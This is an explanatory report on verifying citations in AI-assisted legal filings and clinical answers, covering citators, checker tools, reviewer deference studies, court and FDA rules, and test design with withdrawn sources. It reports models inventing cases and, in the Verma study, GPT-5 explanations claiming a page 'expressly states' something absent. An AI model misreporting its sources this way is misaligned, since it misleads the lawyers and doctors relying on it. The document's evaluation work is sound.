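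The same lawyers cited "Berg v. Knox County", but a search for its Westlaw number found nothing. The only documents on Westlaw that mentioned the case were their own side's briefs. Such a hit shows only that a lawyer cited the case, but a hurried reader could take it as confirmation, so the checker has to find the opinion itself.

After opening the opinion, the checker compares its parties, court and date with those in the citation. A mismatch may be only a typing error. One brief, written before language models were widely used, cited volume 216 of the Federal Reporter for a case that was in volume 276. A search for the case name would have found it.

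If neither search finds the case, it may still exist. Liu and colleagues extracted nearly 28,000 citations from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, and about a tenth had no match on CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. Most of the unmatched citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The court's own docket is the next place to look. A judge checked the docket for "Hogan v. Allstate Insurance", an example in Charlotin's list, and found no case between those parties.

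Developers can automate the lookup with Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. It accepts up to 64,000 characters of text, about 50 pages, and returns a status code for each case citation. The code 200 means a match, 404 means the citation is well formed but not in the database, and 300 means more than one possible match, sometimes because several decisions share a page. Citations after the 250th get the code 429, which means the service did not look them up, so a pipeline that treats only 404 as a failure would pass them unchecked. The pipeline also has to compare the case name in the brief with the name in the record, because the service matches on the citation number. Statutes and journal articles need a different check.

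### Fake cases inside the databases

For a few days in 2023, a search of either major legal database could have found the text of the fake *Varghese* opinion, which both had loaded from the appendix to the *Mata* order. Judge Castel had marked it "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY", but the watermark was probably lost when software extracted the text, like the "RETRACTED" stamps on some medical PDFs. According to UNC Law Library, the publishers replaced the text with an image, which people can read but software can't link from, and added disclaimers.

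Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice above decisions that discuss fake citations. In February 2026, Westlaw's notice on the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *In re Snowflake* (2026) referred to citations "that are incorrect or do not actually exist". By June, Westlaw called them "unverified" and "likely generated by AI tools", and said they were not attributable to the court. Lexis was introducing a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", beside a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. It also planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what was wrong with it.

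The fake citations stay in the court's text, but the publishers remove the links. Both publishers had sometimes linked a fake case to the real case with the same number, so a reader who clicked on the invented name would have reached a real opinion. Lexis's new system is meant to prevent this by quarantining suspect citations.

On 5 June 2026, Lexis had its earlier notice on 889 decisions and Westlaw had its own on 797. The publishers add these notices to their own copies, so a developer who loads the courts' copies gets the fake citations without the warning. A tool built on those copies could retrieve the *Varghese* text as if an appeals court had written it. By June 2026, only one other court had cited the fake case, in *Fletcher*, a decision about fabricated citations.

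### Running the citator

A citator signal shows that something has happened to a case, but often not which of its rules is affected. On Shepard's, an orange square with a Q means that a later source questions the case's validity, and a yellow triangle means possible negative treatment, according to LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*. The checker has to read the later decision to see what it rejected. KeyCite's "Overruled in Part" label identifies the affected point of law, according to Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Edge*. Shepard's also has an "At Risk" signal for cases that may have relied on bad law, which LexisNexis (2025) says now appears in its AI assistant.

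The absence of a negative signal in a citator is weaker evidence that a case is still good law than many lawyers assume. In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three citators had labelled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative. All three agreed on only 53, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026). Shepard's missed or wrongly described the negative treatment 33 per cent of the time, KeyCite 38 per cent and BCite, Bloomberg Law's citator, 72 per cent. These rates don't apply to all cases, because the sample contained only pairs that at least one citator had flagged, so the study also could not count negative treatment that all three missed.

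In a more recent comparison, John Rizner of Filevine, a software company that sells a rival citator, looked up *Freedom Mortgage v. Engel* and found 28 negative decisions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41 per cent. If that is the share of all the decisions found, about 12 were on both lists. A lawyer using only Lexis would then have missed about 16 decisions, and a lawyer using only Westlaw about one.

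A court can also contradict an earlier case without mentioning it, and a traditional citator won't show that conflict. Reading the newest decisions on the same question gives some protection, because they should state the current rule.

### Finding the quotation and reading the passage

The checker then searches the opinion for each quotation, word for word, and confirms the page, because a single word can matter. In a Michigan mortgage case, a lawyer quoted a federal time limit as running from the "first" violation, a word that is not in the statute, and used this to argue that two years of claims were too late.

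Brackets, ellipses and scanning errors can keep a search from finding a genuine quotation, so searching again for a shorter phrase can help. If that fails too, a search of the whole database shows whether the words come from another case. According to Charlotin, searches on Westlaw and Lexis for a quotation attributed to "United States v. Harris" found nothing, and the real case that the lawyer then offered didn't contain it either.

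A paraphrase can be as false as a quotation, so a citation may still be wrong when a lawyer explains, as one did in a dispute reported by Reason (2025), that he had turned quotations into paraphrase and forgotten to remove the marks. A brief in *Whiting* quoted *Adcock-Ladd* as saying that losing a case doesn't make it frivolous. Those words aren't in the opinion, which is about whether lawyers' fees should follow rates in the plaintiff's home market or the defendant's. Without the quotation marks, the brief would still misdescribe the case, and a reader couldn't catch the error by searching the opinion for the quoted words.

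The last and slowest step is to read the cited passage and enough of the opinion to know who is speaking and what the court decided. Legal Tech Monitor describes a brief that cited an appeals court as having held "100% healed" policies illegal. These policies bar employees from returning to work until they have fully recovered. The phrase was in the opinion, but only in the plaintiff's request to return to work. It helps to copy out the sentence that supports the claim, and to treat the citation as unsupported if there isn't one.

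Careful readers can still disagree about whether a citation supports the claim it is cited for. For Verma's *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged the same ten citations from court opinions and ten from briefs. All three agreed on nine of the citations from opinions and eight of those from briefs.

### Recording who checked

A record of each check should give the name of the person who did it, the date, the database and the supporting passage. The date matters because a court may overrule the case between the check and the hearing. If software does the check, it should log each status code and the version of the opinion it compared.

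Recording who checked each citation matters when several people share the work. In a 2026 lawsuit over federal layoffs, a law firm partner used Claude to draft a motion and sent it to an associate for fact-checking. The partner reviewed the cases "generally" but did not check the quotations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*. A name beside each quotation would have shown whether anyone had checked it. In its account of an opinion by Judge Glickman, ComplexDiscovery describes a record of who drafted each section and who verified its citations, and notes that no rule requires one.

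Courts may later ask how citations were checked. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit ordered the lawyers to explain their cite-checking and supply the cited cases with the quotations highlighted, and it rejected their claim that the questions were privileged. A record of the check can't prove that the person who signed it read the case, but supplying a copied passage without opening the opinion is harder than ticking a box.

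### One brief of 30 citations

Suppose a lawyer checks a brief that cites 30 different cases once each. The counts below are illustrative, and each warning concerns a different citation.

| Step | Warnings | Real errors | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the number | 2 | 1 invented case | 1 unpublished decision missing from the free database |
| Compare name, court and date | 2 | 1 invented name on a real number | 1 misspelt party |
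| Run the citator | 3 | 1 case overruled on the point cited | 2 cases criticised on other points |
| Find each quotation | 3 | 2 false quotations | 1 genuine quotation with a scanning error |
| Read the passage | 2 | 1 party's argument and 1 dissent, each presented as the holding | None |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Looking up the numbers would expose one of the seven errors, and comparing the details would expose a second. The other five involve real cases with correct details, so a lawyer who made only these two checks would file all five. Deleting every citation with a warning would remove five sound authorities.

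### What automated checkers can do

Lawyers can buy software for much of this work. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit, in *Dec v. Mullin*, pointed out that lawyers can submit whole briefs to Westlaw or Lexis for checking. Some checkers are free. *Fighting Hallucinations* (Black) lists CaseRead and GroundTruth as free, and LawDroid's CiteCheck AI as free for up to five documents. cite.review's *FAQ* describes a free, open-source checker, and Charlotin's checker, Pelaikan, was free for three documents a month in June 2026.

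Two citation checkers that give the same result may have the same gap in their data. LawDroid's product matches citations against CourtListener, according to LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), and Filevine's collection also comes mainly from CourtListener.

Black gives no accuracy figures for these products. The only claims available for the commercial checkers come from their vendors, and Filevine's are the most detailed. The company ran its checker on 68 briefs containing 2,073 citations, flagged 38.2 per cent for review and classed 8.4 per cent as severe errors. But every brief came from a case in which a judge had already found suspect citations, and the published account gives no false-alarm rate. Filevine also advertises that its citator caught 14 overrulings that KeyCite and Shepard's missed. In all 14, the later opinion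 never cited the earlier case, so citators that work from citations were bound to miss them.

The independent tests measured general models, not the products sold to lawyers. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Claude Code, a commercial agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, was right in 76 per cent of its flags, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5, but missed more errors:

| Inserted error | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Claude Code |
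|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 94% |
| Name and number from different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated content | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% |

(The margins of error reach 16 percentage points.)

The trouble with page numbers arose partly because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved lacked usable text or page numbering. Gaps in the CourtListener database also caused false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 per cent of the real citations missing from it, and GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent.

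To remove the data problem, Verma gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page. They caught at least 93 per cent of citations to the wrong case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 per cent in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation included a claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there, which would have reassured a lawyer who read only the explanation.

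Telling the models to verify the exact page helped, but Verma concludes that it mostly made them more likely to flag any citation, right or wrong. On briefs, false alarms from Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 12 to 37 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, catching 77 per cent of the wrong pages, up from 54 per cent, while its false alarms rose only from 5.4 to 7.1 per cent.

In the 30-citation brief, 25 citations remain after the quotation check, and two of them are unsupported. If Opus 4.6 did as well on misread holdings as on wrong pages, it would on average catch 1.5 of the two and wrongly flag 1.6 of the 23 sound ones. The lawyer could start by reading the flagged citations, but any error the model missed would be among the rest.

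## Relying on professionals to catch the error

Automated checkers miss some errors and raise false alarms, so both professions leave the last check to the doctor who reviews the recommendation or the lawyer who signs the brief. This works only if the professional rejects the tool's wrong answers without rejecting too many of its right ones.

### What physicians did with cited advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The team built CORA, a retrieval assistant that answers from guidelines and a textbook, citing the passages it used. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight Meta model.

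Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. The counts behind the average show how well the physicians worked as a check on the tool (the last two rows follow from the study's totals):

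| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but a wrong one in 67 of the 644 where it was right. These results are a weak argument for leaving the doctor out, because the test favoured CORA. The team used only questions for which CORA had rated the evidence it found as sufficient, and the questions came with a list of possible answers, which doctors don't have with real patients.

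In 48 of the study's decisions, a physician started out right and CORA was wrong. When the physician judged that none of the cited passages supported CORA, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they judged at least one passage supportive, they kept it in only eight of 23. The gap is probably real, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals (79 to 100 per cent and 17 to 53 per cent) don't overlap, but they are wide, so its size is very uncertain.

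It is less clear that the citations caused the gap. The team did not vary the quality of the citations, and a physician already half persuaded by CORA's answer may have been more willing to rate its passages as supportive. The rating could therefore reflect the change of mind rather than explain it. Every physician saw citations, and no group reconsidered the question without CORA's answer, so the study can't show how much of the 11.8-point gain came from the citations, the answers or reconsidering the question.

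The physicians also had more help with the sources than a doctor in a clinic would, because the software highlighted the relevant sentences and required a rating for every passage. Chanda and colleagues reason that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, so the physicians must have misjudged the passages that seemed to. This reasoning holds only if the sources are valid, because a fraudulent trial can fully support a wrong answer.

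Experiments with simpler AI systems found similar deference. In a mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists saw category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

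### Whether people open the sources

These experiments gave the physicians the evidence directly, so they can't show how often a doctor opens a reference unprompted. The studies that counted clicks looked at ordinary users of AI chat. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or just under 10 per cent. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chat systems and found that ChatGPT's users checked the most, clicking on about 12 per cent of references. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

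People may miss a bad reference even when they pay more attention. Participants in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) spent longer on answers that had references, but their trust did not differ significantly when some of the links were invalid.

Even unread citations can make an answer more persuasive. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, which Chanda and colleagues cite, reports that even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust. When participants checked the random citations, they trusted those answers no more than answers without citations. But that comparison rests on few answers, and the people who checked may already have been suspicious.

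Doctors have more reason to check an answer than the public does, but they may not agree on what makes one checkable. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 American physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which. OpenEvidence, which supplied most of the questions and sent out the surveys, came first on every quality. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed little on verifiability, with a kappa of 9 per cent (0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement), compared with 23 to 38 per cent for the other qualities.

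In the main part of that study, the physicians rated "source quality" with the citations hidden. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on this measure, with a win rate 38.8 percentage points above its loss rate. The physicians must have judged the sources from the wording of the answer, which doesn't change when a source is fabricated or retracted. Results were similar for the physicians who saw the citations.

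Doctors interviewed about this describe themselves as careful. Most of the German trainee general practitioners in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said the decision remained theirs, and most had come across errors such as fabricated references. Three said an answer had at some point come close to influencing them strongly.

### Law students as reviewers

The comparable legal experiments used law students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues assigned students legal tasks to complete with Vincent AI (a retrieval tool from the legal publisher vLex), with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), the 127 students left three hallucinations in their work with Vincent AI and 11 in their work with o1-preview. Retrieval apparently gave the students fewer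 hallucinations to catch, but the totals are small and come from 2024 products.

Training did not reliably make students check AI output. For *Borderline disaster* (2025), Armin Alimardani taught law students at the University of Wollongong in Australia how to do so, gave them feedback, and let them use AI for an assignment. Of the 72 students, 28 agreed to let him study their work. Invented sources were rare, but several students cited real sources for claims that weren't in them. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas. In the source, the claim was about shared taxis combined with high-capacity public transport in one mid-sized European city.

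In LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, Alimardani attributes this to "verification drift", in which people start out cautious and then relax as they read one polished paragraph after another. He didn't watch the students work, so this is a hypothesis, and some may have run out of time. He admits that he missed several of the errors himself at first. He found them only by spending hours on each assignment checking claims against sources, which few supervising partners could do for every brief.

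Specific warnings seem to help a little. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning made students significantly more likely to check the summaries but not the mathematics. Some said they had already trusted its mathematics, and some blamed the time limit.

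People may learn more from encountering errors than from warnings. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. But the causation could be reversed, since students who check more will find more fabrications.

The most encouraging result comes from a tool that made checking quicker. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant for debt cases in which the debtor never responds and the court may rule for the creditor by default. The assistant assesses each legal requirement and highlights the supporting quotation or table in the original file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were on average 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster per requirement than those without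 it.

This check is much easier than the ones a research tool requires. The evidence was in a case file of about 55 pages, and the reviewer only had to confirm that it met a known requirement. Someone checking a trial or a precedent has to look outside the document for a retraction or an overruling. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check. Shortening the check may therefore help more than telling people to be careful.

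### Rules for clinical tools

In the United States, human review partly determines whether the FDA regulates a tool. Decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and published studies. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment. The developer must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

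The FDA's current interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, which replaced a version issued on 6 January. The agency defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and observes that urgency makes it worse. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the review criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the criterion on supporting a professional's decision, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm adds that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

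The revision is also more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Previously, the software had to offer a list, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains. A clinician who sees one answer has fewer reminders that alternatives exist, and so has to review it more carefully.

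To help developers satisfy the review criterion, the FDA recommends that they identify their sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how the software works and how they validated it, and point out missing patient information. None of these recommendations mentions checking whether a journal has retracted a source.

The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to make possible, not what clinicians do with it, so a tool could meet it with citations that almost nobody opens. However, the FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. Including some wrong recommendations in a test would show whether clinicians reject them.

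The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover AI in medical devices that need outside assessment, and AI that helps judges research and interpret the law. They generally do not cover research tools that a law firm buys for its own use.

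As passed in 2024, the Act would apply these duties to judicial systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The dates that now apply can be confirmed in the Act's current text.

### Rules for court filings

American courts could punish a lawyer for citing a fake case long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. The rule applies however the lawyer found the case.

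In 2024 the American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow, applied its rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) quotes the opinion's central standard, that the right amount of checking depends on the tool "and the specific task that it performs". A lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

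Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, objects that lawyers can't apply this standard, because nobody has measured how often each tool fails at each task, how serious the failures are, or how likely a reviewer is to notice them. The objection is weaker for fabricated citations, because a lawyer can look up every case without knowing the tool's error rate. Williams also accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate software. The objection is stronger for omissions, because if a draft leaves out the controlling case, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing, and the lawyer has to redo the research to find it.

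In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule requiring everyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft it or that a person had reviewed all the generated text, including the citations and legal analysis, for accuracy. After public comment, the court decided in June 2024 not to adopt the rule. It reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings and that using AI would not excuse a violation.

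The case for certification is that it reminds people to check just before they file, when they can still correct the document. It also makes ignorance a poor excuse and reaches people without lawyers, who may never have heard of Rule 11. The Boston University result gives some support for such reminders, because a warning about one particular failure increased checking for it. Opponents answered that lawyers already had a duty to check, that a special rule could discourage legitimate uses of AI, and that "generative AI" is hard to define when ordinary word processors and search engines include it.

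Requiring a signature may also do little. Williams points out that certifying a review shows that someone takes responsibility for the filing, but doesn't show that the review was any good. One of the law firms in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* had a written policy requiring independent verification, but its lawyer still filed hallucinated citations.

Individual judges have made their own rules. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) counts more than 100 judicial orders, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to requirements to disclose AI use. Lawyers who appear before several judges have to keep track of each judge's rules.

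Florida's Supreme Court tried to end this problem in its own state with *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), decided on 28 May. Under the amended rule, everyone who signs a filing also states that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June, covers people without lawyers, and allows sanctions up to dismissal of the case. In a separate order, the court barred lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, which it called reasonable but a "patchwork".

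The Florida rule regulates citations rather than tools, so a signer doesn't have to know whether a search engine contains a language model. An invented case breaks the rule whether it came from a chatbot or a colleague's old brief. The rule has signers vouch that the filing has good grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but the new statement has no such qualification. If it is read literally, an honest mistake would violate it, though judges can choose whether to impose a sanction.

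However, the statement does not mention whether a case is still good law. It expressly covers whether the case exists and perhaps, depending on how courts read "accurately cited", whether the case supports the point it is cited for. An overruled case exists and a lawyer can cite it accurately, so a lawyer who relied on one would more likely violate the older requirement of good grounds.

In March 2026, New York's court system adopted a policy that permits AI and offers judges a model rule they may impose. Williams reports that the rule requires users to "carefully review" AI-assisted filings and "independently ensure" that the filings contain no fabricated material.

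### Where errors come to light

All of these rules assume a reviewer who may miss the error, but in court other people can catch it too. Filings are usually public, the opposing side gains by discrediting them, and anyone with access to a legal database can look up the cases. A fabricated citation can be found years later because the document is still on the docket.

A clinical answer gets far less scrutiny. American physicians send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day, according to Feng, Patel and colleagues. Typically one doctor reads each answer, and nobody has an interest in challenging it. If the patient gets worse, the illness is an obvious explanation. An investigator who examines the prescription may never learn that a tool suggested it, let alone which paper the tool relied on.

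In medicine, pharmacists, nurses and prescribing software also catch many dangerous orders, but they check the order, not the research behind it. A pharmacist would question a tenfold overdose, but a normal dose of a drug whose trials were fraudulent would look correct.

Default judgments show what can happen in law without an opponent. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor by default. They found that a major defect should have prevented the judgment in 4 per cent of cases, the court should have reduced the amount in 10 per cent, and the creditor should have had to correct errors before judgment in 32 per cent. Court attorneys spent an average of about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements, while the study's trained assistants spent 14 minutes.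 Nothing suggests that AI caused these errors. They went unnoticed because the reviewers were short of time and nobody objected.

The contrast between the professions is therefore largely one of visibility, and this affects how to read the thousands of legal cases beside the few documented clinical ones. The number of known cases is roughly

known cases = uses × share that cause harm × share traced to the tool × share made public

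Suppose clinical tools gave a million answers a day and one in 100,000 contributed to an injury. That would be ten injuries a day, or about 3,650 a year. If people traced and published one in a thousand, the public would hear of about four a year. The public would also hear of about four if injuries were a thousand times rarer and every one became known. A short list of clinical cases fits both possibilities equally well, so it is not evidence that clinical tools are safer than legal ones, or that they are causing great hidden harm.

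The legal count also lacks some figures, although researchers have begun to estimate how many filings involve AI. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged by AI-detection software rose from about 1 per cent in 2023 to about 18 per cent in 2026. Such software makes mistakes, but an increase that large could explain much of the growth in these court cases even if people check as carefully as before.

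The legal cases are useful to medicine mainly because they show how errors get through. An assistant drafts a document, a senior person approves it without reading the sources, and an official-looking reference discourages further questions. Hospitals divide work in much the same way. But courts mostly catch errors that are easy to look up, such as invented references, and a hospital that prepared only for those would miss real papers that don't support the advice.

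### What incident reporting would change

Device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have contributed to. Makers of software outside the device definition have no such duty. The citations that help a tool qualify for the exclusion therefore also help exempt it from the main American system for reporting harm. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but it leaves most medical device reporting to the existing device rules.

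A useful clinical report would contain the question, the answer, the software version, and the sources shown, with their status on that day. It would also record whether the clinician opened the sources, how the error was discovered, and what happened to the patient. Near misses are as important to report as injuries, because a doctor who notices a wrong dose before prescribing it can explain how they spotted it. Reports of both would show which errors professionals catch and which reach the patient.

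As with court filings, estimating an error rate would require independent checks of a random sample of answers, including those that drew no complaint. Clinicians would also need some protection, since few will voluntarily report a near miss that a patient's lawyer could use against them.

When a trial is retracted, a vendor that has stored its answers can find every one that cited the trial, even if no one suspects harm, and use alerts like OpenEvidence's to reach the doctors who received them. The vendor would need only the citation, the date and the user's account, not the patient's details, though the doctor would then have to work out which patients were affected. In law, New York's court system already keeps similar records. It retains the prompts that judges and court staff enter into AI tools, and auditors can inspect them.

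If hospitals adopted such a system, the number of known clinical errors would rise sharply at first, even if the tools were improving. Regulators would need to compare the number of reports with the number of questions asked, which only the vendors currently know.

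## Designing a test that exposes reliance on invalid evidence

Incident reports reveal an error only after someone has noticed it. A hospital, law firm, regulator or developer can find errors sooner by choosing topics where it already knows which sources are invalid and asking the product about them. The test should run on the product staff use, with search switched on, because a model's performance can vary greatly with how the software supplies documents, as Wu and colleagues found with links and full texts.

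### What existing benchmarks contain

Several recent benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) include some kinds of invalid source. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Vals AI, is the closest to a lawyer's ordinary research. It tested 13 models on 413 questions written by practising American lawyers and gave them access to web search and CourtListener. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement listed for the question, about nine on average, and every link led to the authority claimed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9 per cent of the questions correctly.

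Forty-two of the questions concern the validity of a precedent. The models answered 29.0 per cent of these correctly on average, close to their overall rate of 27.2 per cent. An answer could fail by missing any requirement, so the 71 per cent failure rate doesn't measure how often the models relied on overruled cases. The models ran in Vals AI's own research software, so the results don't measure the performance of any product a law firm can buy.

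*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) isolates case status better. The researchers used 239 pairs of cases from Hellyer's 2018 study of citators, including 30 in which the later case showed that the earlier one was no longer valid. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly labelled 70 per cent of those 30. It recognised only five of ten other pairs as harmless citations that a commercial citator had wrongly flagged as negative. But the researchers gave the model the relevant paragraphs, so it never had to find the later case.

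Other legal benchmarks cover invented and misdescribed sources. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models for case citations without search. Low-scoring answers nearly always named a specific case instead of admitting uncertainty. *When Citations Mislead?* gives models a full New York opinion and asks whether it supports a claim. The strongest models reached 97 per cent accuracy, but all the models had more trouble with claims the opinion didn't address than with claims it contradicted. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) scores Chinese legal research reports on whether each authority exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the claim. It does not score whether the authority is still in force.

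| Test | Invalid sources included | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drozdov and colleagues | 42 questions on the validity of precedent | No separate score for relying on an overruled case |
| Demir and Canbaz | 30 invalidated cases | Supplies the relevant passage |
| Zhang and colleagues | 236 overruled cases | Supplies the overruling opinion |
| Liu and colleagues | Invented, misquoted and misdescribed cases | No overruled cases |
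| *When Citations Mislead?* | Misdescribed cases | No overruled cases |
| *LegalCiteBench* | Cases the model invents or confuses | Search switched off |
| Mo and colleagues | 809 questions with altered trials | No retracted papers |
| Labenbacher and colleagues | 15 retracted papers, tested on real products | Small sample, mostly famous papers |

None of these tests presents the same withdrawn source both with and without its withdrawal mark. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, comes closest. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages from European Union legislation and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected wording 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. When each version was dated and labelled as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99 to 100 per cent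 of the time. A test that used only labelled documents would have made those four models look almost perfect.

### Building matched sets

The basic unit of the test is a set of five items about one question. The examples below use the anti-nausea drugs and the California car search discussed earlier.

| Item | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid source | A sound trial of granisetron | *People v. Lopez* |
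| Withdrawn source with its mark | A retracted granisetron trial, with "RETRACTED" in the title and the notice attached | *Arturo D.*, with a heading stating that *Lopez* overruled it on this point |
| The same source without the mark | The same trial as first published | *Arturo D.* as the court issued it |
| Invented source | A made-up trial with a plausible journal and authors | A made-up appeals decision allowing the search |
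| Real source, misdescribed | The sound trial, with a colleague's note reversing its result | *Lopez*, with a note stating that it allowed the search |

The two copies of the withdrawn source must be identical apart from the mark. The other documents should be similar in length, format and age. Ideally, the valid and withdrawn sources should lead to different answers, so that the tool's advice shows which one it followed. If both support the same drug, the advice may look sound even when it depends on the retracted trial.

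Many products accept uploaded files, so an outside tester can control exactly what the tool receives. The tester should leave search on so that the tool can still look up the status of an unmarked paper. Instead of uploading files, a developer can load the documents into a test copy of the product's collection. Testers should also ask some questions without supplying documents, because most users rely on whatever the tool finds. They can't then control which copy of a paper the tool retrieves.

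Invented sources must stay in a private workspace that colleagues can't search, and the tester should delete them after the test. The bixonimania preprints were public, and a journal article cited them. Test questions should contain no real patient or client details.

### Choosing the sources

Obscure retractions make better test items than famous ones, which are more likely to be mentioned in a model's training data. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79 per cent of those, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. A tester can draw papers at random from the Retraction Watch database, then drop any with news coverage or a Wikipedia entry. If the vendor discloses the model's training cut-off, the tester could select half the papers from those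 retracted before that date and half from those retracted after it.

The test should also use papers whose retraction notices undermine the result itself, for example because the data are unreliable. About 10 per cent of the notices for the retracted papers that Gracia matched in peS2o cited duplicate publication, which may leave the findings sound. For legal items, the later court must have rejected the rule that answers the question, and each question should be about the law as of a stated date, as many of those in *Legal Research Bench* are.

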